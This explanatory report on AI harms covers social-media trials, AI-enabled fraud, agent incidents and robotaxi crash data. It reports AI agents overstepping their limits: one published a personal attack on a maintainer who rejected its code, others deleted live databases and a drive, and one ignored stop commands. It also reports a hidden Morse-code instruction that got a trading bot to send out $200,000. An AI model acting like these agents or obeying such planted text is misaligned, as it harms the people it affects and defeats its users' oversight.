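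The best large-scale evidence on mood measures the effect of using a whole platform. Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid more than 35,000 users to deactivate Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. Those who stayed off for six weeks reported better emotional health than those who stayed off for one week, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. These effects are small, and they reflect everything people do on a platform, from reading recommended posts to comparing themselves with friends.

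All these participants were adults, and an average can hide a severe effect on a few people. If a feed greatly worsened the mood of one user in a thousand and didn't affect anyone else, these experiments would probably not detect it. Researchers could not ethically test for such effects by showing self-harm videos to vulnerable teenagers.

### The trials over platform design

The first case about addictive design to reach a jury in Los Angeles ended in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named in court as Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Meta has appealed, and in July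 YouTube said it planned to do the same.

Meta objects that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The verdict could still be right if that is true, because a substantial factor need not be the only cause. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) goes further and argues that experts reject the science behind the case.

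The verdict is weaker evidence about recommendation systems than its publicity suggests. A US law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so the plaintiff's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. These features make it easy to keep watching, but the ranking system selects what comes next. Techdirt objects that the lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's content as product defects. The defendants raised similar objections throughout the trial.

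A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion, but that case concerned privacy and hate speech, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026).

The cases that followed in Los Angeles produced no second verdict. Constantin's *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (2026) reports that a Florida teenager dropped his claim against Meta in July, days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled. Another trial, with two teenage plaintiffs, began in late October. Meta settled with the second plaintiff after jury selection started, and Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled by 2 November, according to Reuters'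 *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

The largest settlement ended a federal trial in Oakland, California, in August. Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion to resolve the claims of 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The judge has approved the part that covers the 29 states in the federal case (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). About 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making their own payments, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

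Most of the agreed changes limit when and for how long teenagers use the apps. One affects recommendations directly by giving users under 18 the option of a feed without personalisation, according to the California Attorney General. Meta says teenagers will be able to make this feed their default and parents can require it. But people often don't change their settings, so an optional feed may change little. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, complains that the deal leaves the underlying business model unchanged and costs Meta roughly ten days' profit a year.

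### Why so little of this harm becomes an incident

An editor at the AI Incident Database needs a specific event. The fields in the CSETv0 scheme on its site include an incident's start and end dates, its location, and whether harm occurred or nearly occurred. A fatal crash has all of these details, but nobody can say on which day an incident began if a teenager's mood worsened over two years of scrolling.

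Recommendations may cause harm even when no single post is harmful, in which case an editor who examined each post separately would find nothing to record. Gizmodo reports that Meta says posts about nutrition, weightlifting or coping with anxiety can be helpful but should not appear repeatedly, and that it is testing limits on how many teenagers see in one go.

Other people never learn that they were harmed. A woman who wasn't shown a job advert doesn't know she missed it, and the skew becomes visible only when someone compares how often the advert was shown to women and to men. Small financial losses are also easy to miss. If a biased ranking cost each of 100 million shoppers 50 cents, the total would be $50 million, but hardly any of them would notice or complain.

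Even a harm that people notice may appear in the archive as a single entry. Paligo gives the example of Facebook's On This Day feature, which reminded users of deaths and breakups and could have upset a very large number of people.

Because of these gaps, the number of entries depends heavily on whether someone sues or conducts an audit, and on how an editor groups the results. Claims Journal reports thousands of pending lawsuits over addictive design. An editor could treat them as one incident about a few companies' products or create an entry for each plaintiff, which would add more than the 1,406 entries Paligo analysed. The gaps do not show that the unrecorded harm is great, and the experiments give some reason to expect small average effects.

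## How do automated posting tools and synthetic media cause harm?

Automated posting tools and synthetic media cause harm mainly through fraud, errors published without review, and sexual images of people who did not consent. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI $893 million in losses from AI-related internet crime, about 4% of all reported losses. AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, have added a smaller group of cases in which no person approved the harmful step.

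### Which steps AI makes cheaper

Someone has to make the harmful material, publish it, get it in front of people and, in a fraud, persuade one of them to pay. AI has reduced the cost of the first step the most. A scammer no longer has to hire an actor or a video editor to fake a video of a prime minister recommending an investment. Publishing also takes less work, because a program can fill in web forms or run hundreds of accounts. A social network's advertising system then finds the people most likely to click.

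Persuading people used to take many hours of human work. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises public complaints about internet crime, scammers now use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target. Suppose one target in 1,000 eventually pays $3,000, so each conversation brings in $3 on average. The scam loses money if a worker's time costs $5 per conversation, but makes $2.90 per conversation if a chatbot does the work for 10 cents. Scammers can therefore profit from approaching people they would once have ignored. This may be one reason Atherton finds fake endorsements by doctors known only in Albania, Kosovo or Croatia.

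AI helps less with collecting the money, which still requires cryptocurrency wallets or bank accounts. It also has not replaced human labour. The FBI reports that the gangs behind most cryptocurrency investment scams are based in Southeast Asia and force trafficked people to run them.

### Errors published without review

NewsBreak, a popular American news app, published a story on 24 December 2023 about a Christmas shooting in Bridgeton, New Jersey, that never took place. The local police called the story entirely false, and NewsBreak removed it four days after publication. Reuters reported in 2024 that the app's AI-assisted articles had also given wrong times for a Colorado charity's food distribution, so the charity had to turn people away. Atherton lists both cases as one entry, Incident 1554.

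People were much more involved in the Deloitte report that Paligo cites. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned it in December 2024 to check whether the system behind its penalties for jobseekers worked as intended. The department agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte's staff also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, without telling the department.

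The finished report attributed two nonexistent books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had written blog posts with similar titles. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by another scholar, Terry Carney. According to Paoli (2025), it also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

A welfare academic noticed the errors, and a journalist questioned the department about them in August 2025, seven weeks after the date of the report. Deloitte apologised at once but, according to the department, did not tell it that AI was the cause. The department demanded the return of the last instalment, A$97,587, or about 22% of the A$439,000 fee. Deloitte has corrected the references and the case summary. It says the errors were limited to these parts and maintains that its findings are unaffected. That may be true, but readers could not check arguments that relied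 on books that did not exist. Fortune (2025) reports similar problems in a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

The Deloitte case is a poor example of an automated posting tool because, although software produced the errors, professionals submitted the document under their own names. Lawyers have done the same with court filings that contained invented citations. NewsBreak is a better example, because a news app that publishes many local stories a day saves money by not having an editor check each one.

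### Deepfake investment scams

In January 2024 the security firm Cybertrace found a Facebook video in which Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, seemed to recommend a cryptocurrency platform called Quantum AI. According to the AI Incident Database's *Andrew Forrest* page, someone had altered footage of a talk Forrest gave in 2023. The OECD's *Deepfake crypto scam impersonates Australian billionaire Andrew Forrest* (2024) mentions a risk of substantial losses but no actual victim.

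Judy Skene, an 86-year-old from Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, saw a Facebook advert in which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, appeared to promote an investment platform. She assumed it was trustworthy and lost more than $900,000, according to Toronto Life's *An Ontario senior lost $900,000 in a crypto scam*. According to the FBI, victims of such scams usually see invented profits on a fake website and discover the fraud only when they try to withdraw their money and the scammers demand taxes and fees. Some then lose more to people who offer to recover the money.

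The Forrest video and Skene's loss each have one incident ID. So does a set of adverts used, according to Atherton, to defraud 5,000 Swedish investors of 500 million kronor. The Quantum AI scam, however, has several entries in the AI Incident Database. One covers the Forrest video, another covers a fake video of Ireland's prime minister, and another gathers reports on the wider scheme, including one about the Forrest video.

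Forrest is suing Meta in California. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, he alleges that thousands of fraudulent Facebook adverts have used his likeness since 2019. Convincing fake video was not cheap in 2019, so the scheme evidently worked without it. His lawyers argue that Meta's AI tools optimised and personalised the adverts, which would make Meta a participant and remove its protection under Section 230. In 2026 Judge Casey Pitts found that Meta had destroyed relevant data or allowed its deletion, which he called gross negligence but not a deliberate attempt to cause harm. He has yet to decide whether Meta is immune.

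A federal court in California has already accepted part of this argument in another case. In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who lost money on a Chinese penny stock said they had responded to adverts with fake endorsements, including one by the television investor Kevin O'Leary. They alleged that Meta's own AI had generated images and text for the adverts. The court held in March 2026 that Section 230 does not protect that degree of participation. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, thinks the ruling should worry many company boards. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reports that the plaintiffs still lost the case.

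### How much fraud involves AI?

The FBI's figures for 2025 are the best official measure. They come from about a million complaints, of which 22,364 mentioned AI.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (faked payment requests) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
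| Fake technical or customer support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

The true share could be much higher, because someone chatting with a supposed adviser may never learn that a program wrote the messages. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and total investment losses demonstrates that many victims do not realise AI was involved. The gap does not demonstrate this, since many of the other scams may not have used AI. The figures could also be too high, because the FBI counts complaints that contain "AI-related information", which might include one from a victim who mentions that a fake platform claimed to trade with AI.

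The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. Most of this difference exists because investment fraud, which involves large losses, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the averages are closer, at about $145,000 with AI and $118,000 overall. There is little sign that AI has shifted losses towards older people. People aged 60 and over suffered 39% of the AI-related losses and 37% of all losses.

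The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both this estimate and the federation's estimate for all online crime are about seven times the FBI's figures, so the federation seems to have multiplied the FBI's figures by the same factor to allow for unreported crime. Its estimates are therefore no better than the FBI's for judging what proportion of fraud involves AI.

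### Mass messages and fake profiles

The security company SentinelOne reported in 2025 that the spam program AkiraBot had tried more than 400,000 websites since September 2024 and got messages through to at least 80,000. The messages advertised dubious search-ranking services to small businesses. AkiraBot sent details of each site to one of OpenAI's models, which wrote a message to suit that business. Spam filters often look for the same text sent to many recipients, so varied wording makes the messages harder to block. A person designed the system and chose its purpose, but nobody needed to read the individual messages. OpenAI disabled the account key after SentinelOne reported it.

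Similar methods can make a political party look popular. Before Bulgaria's 2026 election, a network of allegedly fake Facebook profiles amplified posts by the party There Is Such a People, according to Atherton. The profile pictures were purportedly AI-generated. An image search can expose a fake account that uses a stolen photograph, but a newly generated face has no original to find. The accounts' reactions may also lead a feed's ranking system to show the posts to more real users.

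It is much harder to tell whether such campaigns work. Atherton does not estimate how many Bulgarian voters saw the posts or say who ran the accounts. The 41 political entries he added between February and July 2026 include a YouTube network promoting Alberta's secession from Canada and fake videos of politicians in Kosovo. Most of these entries record that the material circulated but contain little about whether it changed anyone's mind.

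Fakes can also make people doubt genuine evidence. In March 2026, during rumours about the Iran war, Grok reportedly labelled a real video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as a deepfake. Atherton groups this incident with political influence operations, although it was a chatbot error.

### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake can humiliate the person it depicts even when everyone knows it is fake, whereas a scam fails if the victim recognises the deception. In one case in Atherton's roundups, someone reportedly made and sold sexual images of at least 400 minors at a school in Zacatecas, Mexico. Other cases involve blackmail or classmates, and some involve images that the chatbot Grok posted publicly at users' request.

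Little of this harm shows up in financial statistics. Extortion, which includes threats to publish sexual images, accounted for 8% of AI-related complaints to the FBI in 2025 but only 0.3% of the losses.

### Agents that act without approval

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice, according to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent had researched his background for the post.

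The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix errors in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent asked about a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

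The text file defining the agent's personality contained the instruction "Don't stand down". The default version of this file invites an agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when that line had appeared. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. As evidence of autonomy, he cites 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a human to have researched them. But he has no logs of the agent's private instructions and cannot verify the operator's account. 404 Media, in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, is more sceptical because people had recently been caught posing as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

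Even if the operator's account is true, a person gave the agent a public blog and decided not to review what it posted. The technology site Ars Technica then made a similar mistake in its coverage. It published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, and had to withdraw the article. The AI Incident Database lists the agent's post and the withdrawn article as separate incidents.

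Other agents have deleted data. The table describes four cases from Atherton's roundups, with details that the people involved have made public.

| Case | What the agent reportedly did | What people had done |
|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club, a site for online courses | Deleted the live database, its backups and the servers' configuration | The founder let Claude Code run infrastructure commands, and later wrote that he had relied on it too much |
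| A user of Google's Antigravity coding tool | Deleted an entire D: drive | The user asked it to clear a project's temporary files, in a mode that runs commands without asking |
| PocketOS, a software company | Deleted the live database | Someone assigned it a task on a test copy, but it was able to reach the live version |
| Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta | Tried to delete her emails and ignored commands to stop | She gave an OpenClaw agent access to her inbox and told it to wait for her approval |

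In each case a person gave the agent enough access to do the damage but did not ask it to. Yue's case also shows why an instruction is a weak safeguard. An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it summarises older material during a long task. She explained that the summary had left out her instruction to wait. A system that blocked deletions until she clicked a button would not have depended on the agent retaining that instruction.

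### Is the tool the source of the harm?

Atherton distinguishes misuse from malfunction. The agents that deleted data malfunctioned because they did something their users did not want, while AkiraBot's spam was misuse because the bot did what its operator wanted. The OECD, like the AI Incident Database, counts both. It counts Skene's loss because, according to its *AI Deepfake Crypto Scam Defrauds Ontario Senior of $900,000* (2026), the deepfake "directly caused" her to invest.

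"Directly" is too strong. The video got her attention and trust, but criminals chose to deceive her, Facebook carried the advert and a fake platform took her money. The tool was a cause in that she might not have invested without it, but it was not a source of harm in the way faulty brakes are, because it did not malfunction.

The best argument for counting misuse is that the makers of a tool can often prevent it. They can refuse to clone a politician's voice, or close a spammer's account, as OpenAI did with AkiraBot. Leaving out misuse would hide the database's largest group of victims from the companies and regulators best placed to help them. It would also exclude cases in which a company's system may have contributed to the harm, such as the adverts that Meta's AI allegedly improved.

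However, fraud is much older than AI, and an email scam is not usually counted as a failure of email. The database excludes harm that would have happened without AI, but this rule is hard to apply to fraud because editors can only guess whether a doctored photograph would have fooled Skene. As AI becomes a normal part of office work, more scams will involve it, and the count of AI incidents could rise even if the number of people defrauded stays the same. Counting misuse also complicates comparisons with self-driving cars. Most incidents involving those cars are accidents, so the comparison is between crimes committed with software and failures of machines.

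Some cases involve both intentional misuse and a failure by the AI system. In May 2026, a user of X reportedly hid an instruction in Morse code that got a trading bot linked to Grok to send them $200,000 in digital tokens.

Excluding misuse makes the software total much smaller. The first three rows of the table use the editors' groups for the 257 entries added between February and July 2026. The last two rows are rough estimates for Paligo's 1,406 entries and count every entry without a published system type as software.

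| Incidents counted | Software | Physical systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 additions, all | 232 | 25 |
| Without scams, political influence and sexual abuse | 119 | 25 |
| Also without privacy, likeness, agents and cybersecurity | 72 | 25 |
| Paligo's entries, all | about 1,040 | about 370 |
| Without the 38% that MIT's tracker attributes to malicious actors | about 500 | about 370 |

The third row wrongly excludes agents that malfunctioned as well as hackers. Software still leads by almost three to one among the recent entries, but its lead is much less secure in the whole archive. The last row is based on the assumption that no malicious incident involved a physical system, which makes the software figure somewhat too low. But the lead could disappear if many of the entries without a type involve machines.

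The full count is more useful for finding out where AI is helping criminals. But the claim that chatbots and posting tools cause more harm than robots or self-driving cars compares how dangerous the products are, so the counts without misuse are fairer for judging it.

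## How do vehicles and robots cause harm, and how many cases are recorded?

Vehicles and robots cause harm when they fail to detect or misidentify an object, when they encounter a situation their developers did not prepare them for, and when drivers rely too much on driver assistance. Companies have reported about 6,100 to 7,300 crashes to the US road-safety regulator, roughly 30 times the 212 or so incidents in Paligo's category for vehicles and mobile robots. The system was not at fault in many of these crashes, and Waymo's robotaxis crash much less often per mile than human drivers do.

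### How the machines fail

On 22 March 2026, a delivery robot from Serve Robotics reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter after failing to detect the glass. Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco, hit a bus shelter in the city, according to Atherton. Robots have trouble detecting glass because laser sensors measure distance from reflected light, and much of the light passes through the pane or bounces off at an angle. A camera mostly records what is behind the glass, so a robot can mistake a glass wall for open pavement.

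Cars have similar trouble with thin, low or unusual objects. Analysts at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 1,493 crashes involving automated vehicles. In 144 of them, the vehicle drove forward into something other than moving traffic, and about three-quarters of those vehicles hit stationary or miscellaneous objects. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) gives the examples of a chain hanging across a car park and debris that lodged in a wheel well and caught fire as the car drove on.

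Other failures happen when road conditions are unusual. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into a waterway. Water depth is hard to judge from a moving car because cameras and lasers mostly detect the surface. In the same month, Waymo's cars reportedly drove into closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. People drive into floods too, but the cars in a robotaxi fleet run much the same software, so a weakness in one is probably a weakness in all. The shared software also lets the company correct all its cars at once.

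Drivers can also trust driver-assistance systems too much. In March 2018 a Tesla Model X running Autopilot left its lane at a freeway junction in Mountain View, California, sped up to about 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver, Walter Huang. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, found that Autopilot's limitations had caused it to steer into the area between the freeway and an exit. Huang did not react, probably because he was playing a game on his phone and relied too heavily on Autopilot. The board also criticised Tesla for monitoring drivers ineffectively. The state had not repaired the barrier's crash cushion after an earlier collision, which made Huang's injuries worse.

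NHTSA found the same pattern on a larger scale. In an investigation closed in 2024, it reviewed 956 Tesla crashes and identified 211 in which the car hit something in its path although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. Drivers' attention fades because supervising a system is monotonous, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. A more reliable system may make this worse, because it gives drivers fewer reminders that it can fail.

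### What companies must report

In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires certain companies, currently 106, to report crashes on public roads if a driver assistance or automated driving system was running during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The order has different rules for driver assistance, which needs a constantly attentive driver, and automated driving, which does the whole driving task itself under certain conditions. The table shows the current rules from NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

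| What happened | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | No report for this alone | Report within five days |
| Property damage only | No report | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle did the hitting |

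NHTSA has amended the order three times. The latest amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and removed many minor crashes from the reports by adding the $1,000 threshold and no longer requiring companies to report driver-assistance crashes whose only consequence was a tow. It also ended most duplicate reporting by different companies. In 2026 NHTSA rejected proposals to collect near misses and total mileage because it uses the order to detect defects early, not to compare technologies.

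The totals include crashes that the system did not cause. A vehicle can count as involved if someone merely alleges that it contributed to another vehicle's collision, and companies must report before they have verified the facts. In the investigation that ended in 2024, NHTSA excluded 489 of the 956 Tesla crashes because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or there was too little information to judge.

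In crashes involving automated vehicles, another road user usually hits the automated vehicle. Wiacek (2026) reports in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* that another vehicle struck the automated one in 97% of 446 rear-end crashes and 94% of 303 sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction. Espeland's figures add 201 crashes in which one vehicle was reversing, and the automated vehicle was struck in 95% of them. Crashes of these three types in which the automated vehicle was struck make up 63% of the 1,437 crashes involving automated cars and other light vehicles.

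A vehicle can be partly at fault for a crash even when someone else hits it, for example if it braked abruptly or stopped in an awkward place. In February 2025 two Waymo robotaxis allegedly contributed to a bike-lane collision that injured a San Francisco cyclist. Passengers can also cause a crash by opening a door into traffic.

Even a report that the system was "engaged" can be misleading. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article based on NHTSA's files, identifies five crashes that Tesla reported with its own system engaged, although a remote operator was driving the robotaxi.

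### How many crashes have companies reported?

By September 2026, Tesla had reported nearly 4,000 driver-assistance crashes, about 85% of the industry's total, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). That implies around 4,600 crashes across the industry. Tesla's monthly count reached a record 236 in July, even though the 2025 amendment had narrowed the rule.

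Tesla's share is a poor guide to how dangerous its systems are. Lambert believes Tesla's customers drive more miles with driver assistance than any other company's. Tesla can also use data transmitted by its cars to confirm that a system was on, while other manufacturers may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data may report more crashes for that reason alone.

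For automated driving, NHTSA's analysts counted 1,493 separate crashes up to June 2025. Motorhead counts more than 2,700 reports since 2021 from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but one crash can have several reports. Adding driver-assistance crashes to these counts gives a total of between 6,100 and 7,300. The total is growing quickly. NHTSA expects about 3,700 driver-assistance reports and 5,400 automated-driving reports a year, although it made these forecasts to estimate paperwork.

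Reports filed under the order don't show how many people were injured in total, because companies report only the most severe injury in each crash, as Waymo points out. Most of Tesla's reports list the severity as unknown, according to 快科技's *一个月撞207起创纪录！特斯拉自动驾驶事故超2021年全年* (2026), a Chinese summary of an earlier count by Lambert's site, Electrek.

Tesla's filings for July 2026 include four fatal crashes that killed seven people, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). Three of them died in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, when a Tesla turned left across the path of a motorcycle. State police said the Tesla had failed to yield, and Tesla's report confirms that driver assistance was engaged. But Tesla withheld its description of the crash as confidential business information, as it does in 99.9% of its reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system or the driver made the turn. GM,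 Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their descriptions.

More cases have since emerged. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) links the death of a Pennsylvania school board member to one of Tesla's redacted reports, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports another three fatal crashes. Missing data is a problem beyond Tesla. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* criticises the lack of common requirements for recording what these systems do, which makes NHTSA's driver-assistance data less useful.

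These secret reports help explain why the AI Incident Database has so few vehicle incidents. Its editors rely mainly on the news. Local reporters covered the four fatal crashes in July without mentioning driver assistance, so an editor would have had no reason to record them.

Paligo's 212 incidents are equal to about 3% of the number of crashes that companies have reported to NHTSA. The database probably covers an even smaller share of those crashes, because Paligo's category also includes mobile robots, incidents abroad and events without a collision. The database's rules don't explain the gap, since collisions involving automated driving ordinarily qualify for inclusion.

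### Industrial robots and medical devices

Official records cover accidents involving vehicles and robots, but they rarely show whether AI was responsible. Most US employers must notify the Occupational Safety and Health Administration when an accident at work leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in these records from 2015 to 2022, which caused 93 injuries, mainly severed fingers and fractures. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counted 41 deaths, most of them involving stationary robots.

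Many industrial robots only repeat programmed movements, so an editor of the AI Incident Database would probably reject most of these accidents. Even adding all 77 would barely change the comparison with software, but the records leave out states that run their own workplace safety programmes.

Medical devices have a much larger reporting system. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million reports a year of deaths, injuries and malfunctions possibly linked to devices of every kind, but the reports have no separate category for AI failures. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) covered about 950 AI-enabled devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. A recall can happen before anyone is hurt.

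TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, shows how hard the reports are to interpret. Reuters found in 2026 that the FDA had received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and injuries since the manufacturer added AI, compared with eight in the roughly three years before. The rise could be due to wider use, greater attention or a fault in the AI. The device's current owner argues that a report shows only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong. One alleged injury, a stroke after an operation in May 2023, is Incident 1528 in the AI Incident Database.

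### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

A crash rate per mile is more informative than a total, but Waymo is the only robotaxi service that publishes enough mileage data to calculate one. Its figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates from an independent study that IIHS published in July 2026.

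| Type of crash | Who calculated it | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Serious enough to report to the police | IIHS | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Waymo counts the crashes it reports to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. The human rates come from police records and mileage in the areas where Waymo operates, with more weight on the districts its cars use most. Because people do not report every crash, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from police records. Even without this assumption, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would be 74% lower.

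In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of IIHS dealt with the reporting problem differently. They read companies' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. After they removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes, only 22% of the remaining 736 met that standard. Waymo had 64 of the crashes that met it, in about 50 million driverless miles. The method probably makes Waymo look somewhat worse than it should, because people leave about half of all crashes unreported, including some that a reasonable person would report.

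Waymo's advantage varies by city and type of crash. Its rate in the IIHS study was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small sample. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

The human crash rates include drunk and drowsy drivers, so the results do not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person. Waymo cannot adjust the comparison for time of day, and its main cities have little snow. The human benchmark excludes freeways, where crashes are usually less frequent per mile. If Waymo's total mileage includes freeway trips, the comparison slightly favors Waymo.

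Deaths alone are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles on US roads, which would mean only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo therefore combines deaths with serious injuries, but its total is still only about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers.

*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that a trade association for mutual insurers is asking for claims data on causes and repair costs, as well as on the number and severity of losses. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) argues that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. A crash rate might therefore miss a case like the San Antonio flood.

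These results do not apply to other companies. Motorhead counts 24 crashes in nearly two million miles by Tesla's fully driverless robotaxis, or about 12 per million miles. That count includes minor impacts that IIHS would have excluded, so the rate is not directly comparable with Waymo's 1.28. For driver assistance in private cars, there are no independently audited mileage figures for calculating a rate.

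### Would software still lead?

If every crash reported to NHTSA counted as an incident, vehicle incidents would far outnumber software incidents. The table compares several ways of counting vehicle incidents with the roughly 690 software incidents implied by Paligo's figure of 49% of 1,406.

| Vehicle incidents counted | Vehicles | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Paligo's vehicles and mobile robots | 212 | 690 |
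| All crashes reported to NHTSA | 6,100–7,300 | 690 |
| Automated driving only | 1,500–2,700 | 690 |
| Automated driving, only crashes serious enough to report to the police | 330–600 | 690 |

The last row is a rough estimate because it applies the 22% from the IIHS study to NHTSA's whole period. Software would still lead in that row, probably by more if crashes that someone else caused were also left out. But leaving out driver assistance removes most of the serious crashes. Companies generally have to report driver-assistance crashes only if they involve a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or an impact with someone outside a car, so few of the reported ones are trivial.

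It is not known how often driver assistance was to blame for the 4,600 crashes. If it contributed to 15% of them, those 690 crashes alone would match Paligo's total for software. In NHTSA's investigation of Tesla, an attentive driver could have avoided or reduced the severity of 211 crashes, or 22% of those reviewed. The same share of 4,600 would be about 1,000 crashes, which is more than Paligo's software total and close to 1,040, the highest estimate for software in its data. But the share may have changed since 2023, and Tesla's redactions prevent anyone outside the company and NHTSA from checking.

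But adding official crash reports to the vehicle count would be unfair if software incidents were still counted mainly from the news. No order requires chatbot companies to report every serious harm within five days, or social networks to report every scam advert. Some official figures for software do exist: the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025 alone, about three times as many as all the vehicle crashes in the table.

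The two sources would also have to count incidents the same way. Under NHTSA's order, 100 similar crashes count as 100 events. The AI Incident Database has a single entry, Incident 1585, for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake over harmless images. If each banned user counted as a separate incident, that entry alone would add more incidents than carmakers and robotaxi companies have reported in total.

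## Does a larger number of incidents mean a greater danger?

A larger number of incidents does not by itself mean a greater danger. People may use one kind of system far more than another, journalists may report its failures more often, and some incidents are far more severe than others. Based on Paligo's totals, vehicles could do harm 150 times as often per hour as software, or less often than software, depending on what one assumes about use and reporting.

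### Exposure, rate and recording

An incident count combines three quantities, as Mengesha and colleagues explain: how much people use a system (its exposure), how often it does harm per unit of use, and how likely someone is to notice and report the harm. As a formula:

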